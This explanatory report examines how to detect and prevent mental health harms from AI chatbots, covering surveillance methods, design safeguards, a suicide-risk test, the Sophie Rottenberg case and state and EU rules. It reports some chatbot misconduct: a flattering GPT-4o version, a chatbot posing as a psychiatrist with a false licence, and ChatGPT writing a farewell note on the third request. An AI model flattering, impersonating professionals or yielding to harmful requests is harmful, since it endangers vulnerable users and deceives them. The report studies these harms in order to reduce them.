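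On 370 conversations rated by people, their classifier had 87% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If it had wrongly flagged 5% of all unrelated conversations, false flags could account for nearly all of the 4.90%. Its false-flag rate was probably lower on the full collection, assuming the 370 contained more borderline cases than usual. McBain and colleagues suggest that future studies report crises, requests for clinical help and everyday emotional talk separately, which would make it easier to compare figures between companies.

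### What drug safety can teach

Drug regulators have a similar problem. Trials before approval usually include at most a few thousand people, so rare side effects become apparent only after many more people have taken the drug. Medicine has several ways to look for these effects.

| Method | With drugs | What it would need for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse event reports | Doctors and patients tell a regulator about suspected side effects | A public form that asks which chatbot and version the person used, when, and how well they were before |
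| Registries | Clinics enrol patients before anyone knows how they will fare, then follow them all | Clinics that ask every new patient about chatbot use and also follow those who don't use one |
| Linked records | Researchers match prescriptions with later diagnoses | Records of chatbot use matched, with permission, to health records |
| Staged release | Some areas or patients get a treatment before others | Random assignment to the old or new version, with the same questionnaires for both groups |

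#### Reports and news stories

Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme for reporting side effects in 1964, after the drug thalidomide caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on AI and psychosis, proposes extending the scheme to mental health harms from AI and calls for regulators to make this kind of surveillance mandatory.

Reports can reveal a suspicious pattern even though nobody knows how many people took the drug. Suppose 60 of 400 reports about a new version of a chatbot mention delusions (15%), compared with 150 of 3,000 reports about other chatbots (5%). Drug regulators would often treat a ratio of three as a reason to investigate. The ratio doesn't prove that the new version causes delusions, because one famous case can prompt many people to report the same problem with the same chatbot.

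Reports worked well for thalidomide because the defects were extremely rare in babies whose mothers had not taken it. Psychosis and suicide are much more common without any chatbot, so reports of them can suggest a problem but can't establish how big it is.

Reports of harm also come from people who choose to make them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 95 accounts from people who believed a chatbot had damaged their mental health and 90 from relatives, friends or partners. Many described delusions, long hours of use, and a chatbot that had seemed to agree with the user. These accounts help researchers decide what to look for, but the survey covered only cases in which someone reported harm.

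News stories are a still more selective kind of report. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found 71 articles about only 36 cases. Suicide was the outcome in 57% of the reports with enough information to classify, because journalists cover deaths more than less severe distress. Only one of 61 reports cited police or medical documents. Some of the review's percentages are based on articles instead of people, so a death that six newspapers covered would count six times.

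News stories can't establish a rate, because nobody knows how many cases they missed. Dividing 36 by 900 million would suggest that chatbots are almost perfectly safe, which is as unjustified as inferring from the headlines that they are deadly. Clinicians' stories have the same weakness. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* reports that a forensic psychiatrist had evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies, two of whom had delusions that chatbot use had intensified. Those figures give a proportion, but only for a very unusual group.

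Incident databases can add errors of their own. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database, says that a Danish study of 54,000 patients found that chatbots can worsen delusions and suicidal thoughts. The researchers had explicitly said that their study did not show cause and effect. Anyone who treats every database entry as a confirmed harm will therefore overcount.

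#### Registries and health records

The Danish study is a first step towards using health records to detect harm. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The notes of 126 patients contained these words. The researchers judged that a chatbot might have done harm in 38 cases, most often by reinforcing delusions. In 32 cases, patients seemed to have used one constructively, for example to understand their symptoms.

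Thirty-eight out of 54,000 is 0.07%, which matches OpenAI's figure for possible psychosis or mania only by coincidence. Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, so the true number of cases could be much higher. Østergaard says in Aarhus University's *New research* that the study found only a small fraction of the cases. He also attributes part of the rise in such notes to greater awareness among staff.

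*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, a similar study at Vanderbilt University's hospital, shows why someone has to read the notes. Of 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI, 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded conversations with a chatbot, and a simple word search would have counted them as possible victims. Another 28 appeared to have psychosis linked to chatbot use, and for 17 of those it was their first episode. Most of these cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but chatbot use and staff awareness were also growing then, so the timing is weak evidence against that model.

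Neither study shows which came first, the illness or the heavy use. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist quoted by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2026), had a patient who took many showers when becoming manic, although the showers did not cause the mania. Heavy chatbot use could be a symptom in the same way. It could also trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or worsen an illness that was already developing. Sarma and colleagues at UCSF and Stanford planned to start comparing patients' chat logs with their treatment records in 2026.

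With dates from both sources, researchers could compare each patient's symptoms in weeks of heavy chatbot use with their symptoms in other weeks. This controls for lasting differences between people, such as a family history of psychosis, but not for things that change from week to week, such as lack of sleep, which may increase both chatting and symptoms. A patient registry, such as one for bipolar disorder, would add people who never use chatbots, though they may differ from users in other ways.

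#### Releasing updates in stages

Random assignment deals with most of these problems. From 2019, randomly chosen areas of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi received a new malaria vaccine before others. An earlier trial had found more meningitis among vaccinated children, and the staged introduction allowed researchers to check whether the vaccine was the cause. They found no sign that it was.

A chatbot company could do the same with each major update by randomly giving the new version to some consenting users, keeping similar users on the old one, and comparing how many in each group had deteriorated after six weeks. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o to everyone within two days, so no comparable group remained on the old version. A staged release would also have exposed far fewer people to the flattering version.

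The company should decide in advance which kinds of users to examine separately. Suppose an update harms only people prone to mania, who make up 1% of users, and raises their deterioration rate from 10% to 20%. The overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.1%, and detecting that would take about 750,000 people in each comparison group. Among people prone to mania, about 200 in each group would be enough. To find them, the company would have to ask about 20,000 users in each group about past episodes of mania, some of whom will not want to answer.

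The company should also set a rule for stopping early before the test starts. If it checks the results ten times during the test and treats any significant difference as a warning, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. Drug trials use stricter thresholds for the early checks so that the overall chance of a false alarm stays at 5%.

A staged release can show that a new version is worse than the old one, but both could be worse than no chatbot. To test for that, researchers would have to offer some people a chatbot later than others, which is difficult when everybody can already get one free.

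### Consent, privacy and access to the data

In 2012, Facebook altered the mix of positive and negative posts that 689,003 users saw, to test whether this changed their mood. When the results appeared in 2014, many people were angry that Facebook had not asked users for permission. Accepting a company's terms of service is a poor substitute for informed consent to a mental health study, even if the company would have changed the product anyway. If the company randomly assigns versions among users who agree to take part, the comparison between versions is still fair, even though these users will differ from those who refuse.

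Some methods protect privacy but limit what researchers can learn. Sharma and colleagues had a language model summarise groups of conversations, so that researchers could see general patterns without reading what any user had written. But for privacy reasons they could look only at single conversations, so they could not follow anyone over time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a different compromise, in which short safety notes about people at serious risk carry over from one conversation to the next for a limited time. The notes help ChatGPT respond to a person in danger, but some users may object to any record of their worst moments.

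Matching chats to medical records is even more sensitive, because an employer or insurer could misuse the result. But researchers may not need to hold the data. In Britain, the OpenSAFELY system lets them analyse patients' records without seeing them. A trusted body could match chatbot use to diagnoses in a similar way and release only totals. Even totals could identify someone if they were small, so the Danish researchers could not publish exact numbers for any category with fewer than five patients.

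Companies currently decide what outsiders learn, though they sometimes publish bad news. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, reported that users gave more thumbs-up ratings to the conversations most likely to mislead them. But companies have no general obligation to run or publish such studies. Independent researchers would need to know which users received which version, how many dropped out of each group, and how the rest scored. They would also need the right to publish without the company's approval. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to some data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but it was written mainly for social media and search, so it is less clear how far it helps with chatbots.

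Without such access, outsiders can only test a chatbot from the user's side. For the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers from the American non-profit Common Sense Media discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's. The parent accounts received no alerts. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after accounts are linked, and that most of the tests had probably finished by then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. OpenAI's logs would presumably settle the disagreement, but Common Sense Media can't see them.

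## Safeguards in the design of an AI counsellor

Even good monitoring finds harm only after it has begun, so therapists also try to prevent it, mostly through habits that clients barely notice. They explain what therapy involves, check that it suits the person, agree on its purpose and plan how it will end. A chatbot could copy many of these habits, but the evidence that they protect clients is limited because researchers have seldom tested what happens without them.

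### Consent and assessment

Informed consent means the client knows what the treatment is, what harm it could do and what else she could try. In Crawford's survey, clients who felt well informed before therapy were less likely to report lasting bad effects, though hindsight may explain some of the difference.

Warning people about harms can also produce complaints. In 1987 Martin Myers and colleagues looked back at a drug trial for heart patients at three centres. At two of them, the consent form mentioned stomach side effects, and six times as many patients withdrew because of minor stomach complaints as at the third. Serious stomach problems were no more common at those two centres. A notice about AI counselling should therefore focus on harms that the client can act on. It might say that some people feel worse after weeks of these conversations or start to see less of their friends, that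 the chatbot tends to agree too readily, and that in three weeks it will ask how the client is doing.

A general-purpose chatbot should warn users about dependence when they first bring up an emotional problem. A year later, someone who signed up to get recipes will not remember a warning they saw at sign-up.

A therapist usually spends much of the first session on assessment, asking about past episodes of mania or psychosis, drinking, suicidal thoughts and other treatment. In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked a panel of advisers about a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe for depression. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the panel wanted a clinician to examine every patient first, partly because drug use or a metabolic illness can cause similar symptoms. The panel was more comfortable with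 the chatbot treating mild depression than moderate or severe depression.

Asking about suicide doesn't seem to put the idea into someone's head. Tommy Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of this in 2014, and none found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts. Predicting who will attempt suicide is difficult. Joseph Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies in 2017 and found that the usual risk factors predicted suicidal behaviour only slightly better than chance. NICE therefore tells clinicians not to use risk scales for prediction. A chatbot should ask about suicide to find out what a person needs now, and shouldn't treat a low score as proof that they are safe.

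A purpose-built chatbot can turn away people it can't help safely, but a general-purpose one can't do this in practice, because anyone can get around the screening by claiming to be writing a novel. It could instead adapt to what it learns about a user. If a man who has mentioned an earlier manic episode describes ambitious plans at two in the morning, the chatbot could stop encouraging them and ask whether he has slept.

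### Goals, reassurance and endings

Georgiana Tryon and colleagues pooled 54 studies in 2018 and found that clients who agreed more closely with their therapists about goals tended to have better outcomes (a correlation of 0.24). Clients who are already improving may also feel more agreement, so agreement may only partly explain the better outcomes. Agreed goals are also the main protection against value imposition. A chatbot could ask clients what they would like to be different in two months, record the answer in their own words, and let them change it at any time. If a man's goal is to be less lonely, spending two hours with the chatbot every evening would then look like a problem, even if he enjoys it.

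Limits on reassurance also depend on the user's agreement. Suppose a woman with OCD has told the chatbot that she wants to stop checking. It answers her question about germs fully the first time. When she asks again that evening, it reminds her that she wanted to stop and offers to help her wait ten minutes. Without that agreement, the same reply could seem cold, one of the trade-offs Weilnhammer and colleagues describe. The rule also needs exceptions, because someone who keeps asking whether her partner's behaviour is dangerous may have good reason to.

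Fixed time limits have less support than planned endings. In 2015, William Stiles and colleagues examined the records of 26,430 clients in British services who had planned endings and at most 40 sessions. About 60% recovered, and the rate was similar for short and long treatments. The most likely explanation is that people improve at different speeds and stop when they feel well enough. A chatbot could therefore set a date to review the client's progress against her goals, instead of a date to cut her off. If she is doing well at the review, it would wind down the conversations as a CBT therapist would.

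The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) recommends that developers encourage breaks, make chatbots seem less human, and limit their memory so that users don't get the illusion of a continuous relationship. Limiting memory seems sensible for preventing dependence, but a chatbot that forgets everything can't review a client's goals or notice that she has been getting worse for a month. A developer could let it remember her goals and any serious warning signs, but not the details that mainly make it feel like an old friend.

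### Supervision

In a 2006 study, Matthew Bambling and colleagues randomly assigned therapists treating 127 depressed clients to work with or without supervision. Clients of the supervised therapists ended up less depressed and reported a better relationship with their therapist. The supervised therapists had a supervision session before treatment began, so some of the benefit may have come from that preparation. Which supervisor a therapist has may matter little. In a 2016 study of 23 supervisors at a Canadian agency, Tony Rousmaniere and colleagues found that differences between supervisors explained less than 1% of the variation in clients' outcomes.

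Clinicians could supervise a chatbot by reading a random sample of conversations from users who have agreed to this. By the same arithmetic as for rare adverse events, a clinician who reads 300 conversations has a 95% chance of coming across a fault that occurs in 1% of all conversations, however many millions there are. Correcting the fault then helps every user. Finding shared faults this way takes little of a clinician's time, provided that the fault is visible in a single conversation. This supervision does almost nothing for a particular client, because the clinician will almost certainly never read that client's conversation.

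A second AI model could read every conversation and cover those clients too. But models tend to make similar errors, so it might miss the same things as the first, and clinicians would still have to check its judgements.

### Stepped care and transfer to a person

In stepped care, clients start with the least intensive treatment likely to help, such as a workbook with a few phone calls, and move up if it doesn't work. In 2015, Annemieke van Straten and colleagues pooled trials of stepped care for depression and found a modest advantage over usual care (0.34 standard deviations after six months). Some people do better if they skip the first step. In 2022, Jaime Delgadillo and colleagues reported a trial with 951 English clients in which therapists either used stepped care or consulted a program that sent complicated cases straight to more intensive treatment. With the program, 52% improved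 reliably and recovered, compared with 45% under stepped care.

A chatbot could be the first step in getting help, but only if there is further care for users to move on to. Most chatbots offer only a telephone number, which many people don't call. In 2019, Adam Jaroszewski and colleagues tested a simple improvement on Koko, an online support service. When a user seemed to be in crisis, the program asked what might stop them from contacting a crisis service and responded to that worry, for instance by explaining what happens on a call. People who got this were 23% more likely to say later that they had used a crisis service than people who got only the usual referral. The result relies on self-reports, but any chatbot could easily add this step.

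### What developers have built and tested

The scoping review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* looked at 21 studies of purpose-built chatbots from 11 countries. Most of the chatbots had at least one technical safeguard, usually extra training or standing instructions. Fewer added filters, fixed rules, or programs that look for signs of risk. Developers commonly told users at the start what the chatbot was for. But few chatbots had people overseeing conversations, most plans for referring users in a crisis were underdeveloped, and few studies tracked adverse events systematically. Some chatbots missed suicidal thoughts or gave wrong clinical information.

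*Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and came to a similar view. Only three mentioned possible harms, and none had systematically checked the chatbot's safety with high-risk users. Both reviews stopped searching in mid-2025 and cover mainly research projects, so some commercial products may be better. But the assumption that a purpose-built chatbot must have better safeguards than ChatGPT looks doubtful.

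#### A test for suicide risk

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe how it works. One language model plays 100 invented people, of whom 30 are at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at none. They differ in age, isolation and willingness to talk about suicide. Each has two conversations with the chatbot, of up to 30 turns. A second model then judges five things:

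- whether the chatbot noticed possible risk
- whether it asked about the risk
- whether it guided the person to human help
- whether it was supportive
- whether it was honest about being an AI and avoided encouraging harm

The judging model answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes-or-no, starting with the most serious faults. A developer can therefore see exactly what went wrong, which is more useful than a single score.

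In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked the judging model against licensed clinicians who had rated the same simulated conversations. They corrected for agreement by luck:

corrected agreement = (observed − expected by chance) ÷ (1 − expected by chance).

Corrected for chance, the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.77, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. If chance would produce agreement half the time, 0.77 means two clinicians gave the same rating in about 89% of cases. The model's slightly higher figure doesn't show that it is a better judge than a clinician, because a consensus evens out individual clinicians' quirks.

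This is solid evidence that the model applies the clinicians' standard. Nobody has shown that chatbots with better scores prevent suicides. Most of the researchers work for Spring Health, a company that sells mental health care, but the code is public, so others can check their work. Each test conversation starts afresh, and the scores don't reflect anything outside the text, such as a pop-up or a call from a trained person. The test covers only suicide risk, so a chatbot could score very well and still make its users dependent on it.

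#### OpenAI's alerts and safety notes

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature for adults (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The user names one adult, who must accept within a week. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A small trained team then reviews the case, ideally within an hour. If the team agrees that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message that self-harm came up, with a request to check in on the user but no details of the chat.

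The human review should stop many of the software's false alarms. But users who hide their distress from everyone may be the least likely to sign up, and OpenAI has not published how many users have signed up.

OpenAI also tested the short safety notes that carry over between conversations. It reports that safe responses improved by 50% after its May update in long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Across separate conversations, the improvement was 39% with the model that was then ChatGPT's default. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a rise from 20% to 30% and a rise from 60% to 90% are both improvements of 50%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for accuracy, so some contained mistakes. They cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so a user who slowly becomes more depressed without mentioning any of these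 would not trigger one.

### Sophie Rottenberg and the conflict over privacy

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, became anxious and depressed in the autumn of 2024. She moved in with her parents, who helped her find a therapist and doctors. She also used instructions she had found on Reddit to have ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry. She died by suicide in February 2025. Her therapist had not known that she was suicidal. Months later, a friend found the ChatGPT conversations on Rottenberg's laptop, and her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared nearly 1,800 pages of them for NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

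When she told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, it did some of what a clinician would want, advising her to see a professional, make a safety plan and contact 988, the American crisis line. But it put this advice in a long list, which her mother thinks was easy to ignore. People also usually make a safety plan with someone who then follows up. In a 2018 study of 1,640 emergency patients, Barbara Stanley and colleagues found that 3% of those who made a plan with staff and received follow-up calls showed suicidal behaviour in the next six months, compared with 5% of those at other hospitals who did not.

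The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, said that ChatGPT answered each request but didn't respond to Rottenberg's state of mind. It never explored why she didn't want to tell her therapist. It also twice declined to write a note to her parents, but wrote one when she asked a third time.

#### The case for escalation

Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have shown more of her distress to people who could have helped, and might still be alive. On this view, the privacy of the chats did harm because they comforted her daughter just enough that she kept her worst thoughts from everyone else. Reiley also objects that ChatGPT never assessed how likely her daughter was to attempt suicide, as a therapist would have, and she is pressing for regulation. In most places, a human therapist may break confidentiality when a client's life is in danger, which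 is a reason to let a chatbot acting as a therapist do the same. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher, suggested to NPR that a trained person should be able to join the conversation.

Nobody can know what would have happened. In an essay quoted by the blog Up@dawn 2.0 (2025), Reiley wrote that Harry had not killed her daughter but had catered to her impulse to hide the worst. The essay also says that two months before her death, the daughter told her parents she was suicidal, though she played it down. Telling them was therefore not enough on its own to prevent her death.

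#### The case for privacy

People often hide suicidal thoughts from therapists because therapists can act on what they are told. In a 2020 study by Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber, 70% of 66 therapy clients who had hidden such thoughts said they feared practical consequences, above all being sent to hospital against their will. Almost half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced. If chatbots start to alert other people, some users will probably hide suicidal thoughts from chatbots too. An alert can also do direct harm, for example if a violent parent learns from it that their son has been talking about his home life.

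The effect of an alert policy depends on two things:

people who reach help = people who confide × share of them whom the response gets to help.

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people in serious danger would confide in a chatbot that never tells anyone, and that its encouragement gets 10% of those 600, or 60 people, to proper help. If the possibility of an alert reduces the number who confide to 400, the alerts do better only if they get more than 15% of those 400 to proper help. The comparison also depends on what happens to the 200 who no longer confide. Reiley's argument implies that some would tell a friend instead, while Blanchard and Farber's results suggest that many would tell nobody. No one has measured any of these numbers for a chatbot.

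The clients in that study also wanted to know exactly what would get them sent to hospital, which suggests a partial solution. A chatbot could explain before any crisis what it would do and whom it would contact, and let the user choose the person. Trusted Contact does roughly this. Wilcox calls it a step in the right direction, but a small one, since a user can switch to another account, and a friend who declines the invitation may add to the user's distress.

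A chatbot can also do more without breaking confidentiality. It could have asked Rottenberg what she feared would happen if she told her therapist, and offered to help her write two sentences to read out at her next appointment. The experts NPR (2026) interviewed think general-purpose chatbots have become much safer since her death, but most of the changes concern recognising danger and refusing requests rather than helping someone open up to another person, which is harder and at least as important.

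### The rules in December 2026

No US state or federal law sets one standard for AI counselling. In *U.S. states are all over the map*, Lopopolo (2026) describes the main approaches:

- **Illinois** (August 2025) forbids AI from holding therapeutic conversations or making treatment decisions on its own, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may use it for clerical work. The law exempts peer support, pastoral counselling and apps sold only as self-help.
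- **Nevada** (June 2025) forbids companies from offering chatbots built to provide mental health care or claiming that theirs can. Fines go up to $15,000. The law also keeps AI out of school counselling.
- **Utah** (March 2025) allows mental health chatbots if they say that they are AI before the first conversation, after a week's absence and whenever a user asks. Companies may not sell users' health information or use what they type to choose advertisements.
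- **New York** (in force since November 2025) requires companion chatbots to detect signs of self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also remind users every three hours that they are not human.

California's companion chatbot law has required similar disclosure and crisis plans, along with regular breaks for minors, since January 2026 (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). In September the state added limits on chatbot sessions in a set of child protection laws (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). A stricter bill would have let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy, which was its sponsor's aim (Ibarra, *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice*, 2026), but the governor vetoed it (The Professions Cloud, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*, 2026).

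Five more states passed restrictions on AI therapy chatbots in 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, though Rhode Island's law takes effect only in January 2027. Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) counts these five, along with Illinois and Nevada, as bans. "Ban" is too strong for Tennessee, which only forbids AI systems that present themselves as qualified professionals. Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026) uses a wider definition that includes companion chatbots and counts 18 laws in 16 states. More laws may follow, since Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

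States can also use older laws, as Pennsylvania did in May 2026 when it sued Character.AI after one of the company's chatbots posed as a psychiatrist and gave an investigator a false licence number. Families have sued too, and OpenAI reported in February that a California court had combined several mental health cases about ChatGPT.

Medical device law has so far had little effect on chatbots. The FDA panel wanted long independent trials, overuse warnings, a fixed period of use and a single button for reaching help. But according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), its chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, which include the chatbots most people use. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, but its discussion paper was not new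 policy, as MedTech Dive points out. By late September the FDA had authorised no generative AI product for a mental health condition, according to Moen's *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (2026).

The United Kingdom and the European Union likewise regulate software as a medical device mainly according to the purpose its maker states. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression needs clinical evidence, but one that sells a general assistant usually doesn't, even if millions of people use it for the same purpose. In 2025 Britain's medicines regulator published guidance on when mental health software counts as a medical device. NICE has conditionally recommended some digital therapies for use in the NHS with a practitioner's support.

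The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that uses manipulative techniques or exploits people's vulnerability in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also requires that people be told when they are talking to an AI. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that lawmakers agreed in spring 2026 to simplify parts of the Act.

| Rule or advice | Deterioration | Dependence | Value imposition |
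|---|---|---|---|
| American Psychological Association's advisory | Says chatbots should not replace a therapist, and asks for crisis safeguards | Asks for breaks, less memory and fewer humanlike features | Notes the Western slant of training data |
| Illinois, Nevada and similar bans | Block products sold as therapy, whether good or bad | The same | The same |
| Utah | Mostly disclosure | Not addressed | Limits advertising in conversations |
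| New York | Self-harm only | Reminders every three hours | Not addressed |
| California | Crises only | Breaks and session limits for minors | Not addressed |
| FDA panel's advice | Trials, assessment and monitoring | Overuse warnings and a fixed period of use | Not addressed |
| UK and EU | Evidence for products with a stated medical purpose | Little | The EU bans harmful manipulation |

Most of the laws focus on crises and false credentials, which are easy to define. Slow deterioration without a crisis gets little attention outside device regulation. The reminders that a chatbot is software may do little to reduce dependence, since most people attached to one already know this.

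Regulation barely addresses value imposition. The EU's ban would cover deliberate manipulation but probably not a chatbot's mild, unintended preference for independence over family duty. Governments have some reason for caution, because a law on which outlook a chatbot may favour could impose the government's own values. In the United States, such a law might also fail the free-speech test that the Supreme Court applied to Colorado's conversion therapy law. A rule could avoid this by requiring companies to publish how their chatbots respond to people who want opposite things, without prescribing the right answer.

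### What strict limits cost

The American Psychological Association acknowledges that a chatbot may be the only private outlet for some young people, such as those whose home is unsafe. The FDA panel thought an automated therapist could particularly help people in rural areas. The head of Earkick, a mental health app, told Newsday that millions of people use these tools and will not give them up. She is probably right, though she has an interest in saying so.

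Whether a ban protects people depends on where they go instead. Suppose a state blocks an app that 100,000 residents use. Ten thousand find a therapist, and 4% of them deteriorate, which is the median rate in the depression trials. The other 90,000 get no treatment, and 9.1% of them deteriorate, the same rate as the controls in the trials of self-guided programmes. That makes 400 + 8,190 = 8,590 cases, so the ban reduces deterioration only if more than 8.6% of the app's users would have got worse. If the app did as well as the self-guided programmes (5.8%), banning it would add about 2,800 cases.

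Many of the 90,000 would probably turn to a general-purpose chatbot. The bans in Illinois and Nevada mainly target products sold as therapy, so they could drive people from an app with some clinical supervision to one with none. The makers of Ash, a purpose-built app, made this complaint when they withdrew it from Illinois. There is still a reasonable case for banning products that claim to be licensed professionals, because people may give up real treatment for them.

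A clear warning, a written goal or a review after six weeks takes almost no help away from users, but excluding everyone with severe depression takes away a great deal. These people could be harmed most by going without help, and they may already have waited months for an appointment. A chatbot that can't safely treat someone can still keep talking to her while it helps her find a person who can, and ask the next day whether she reached them.
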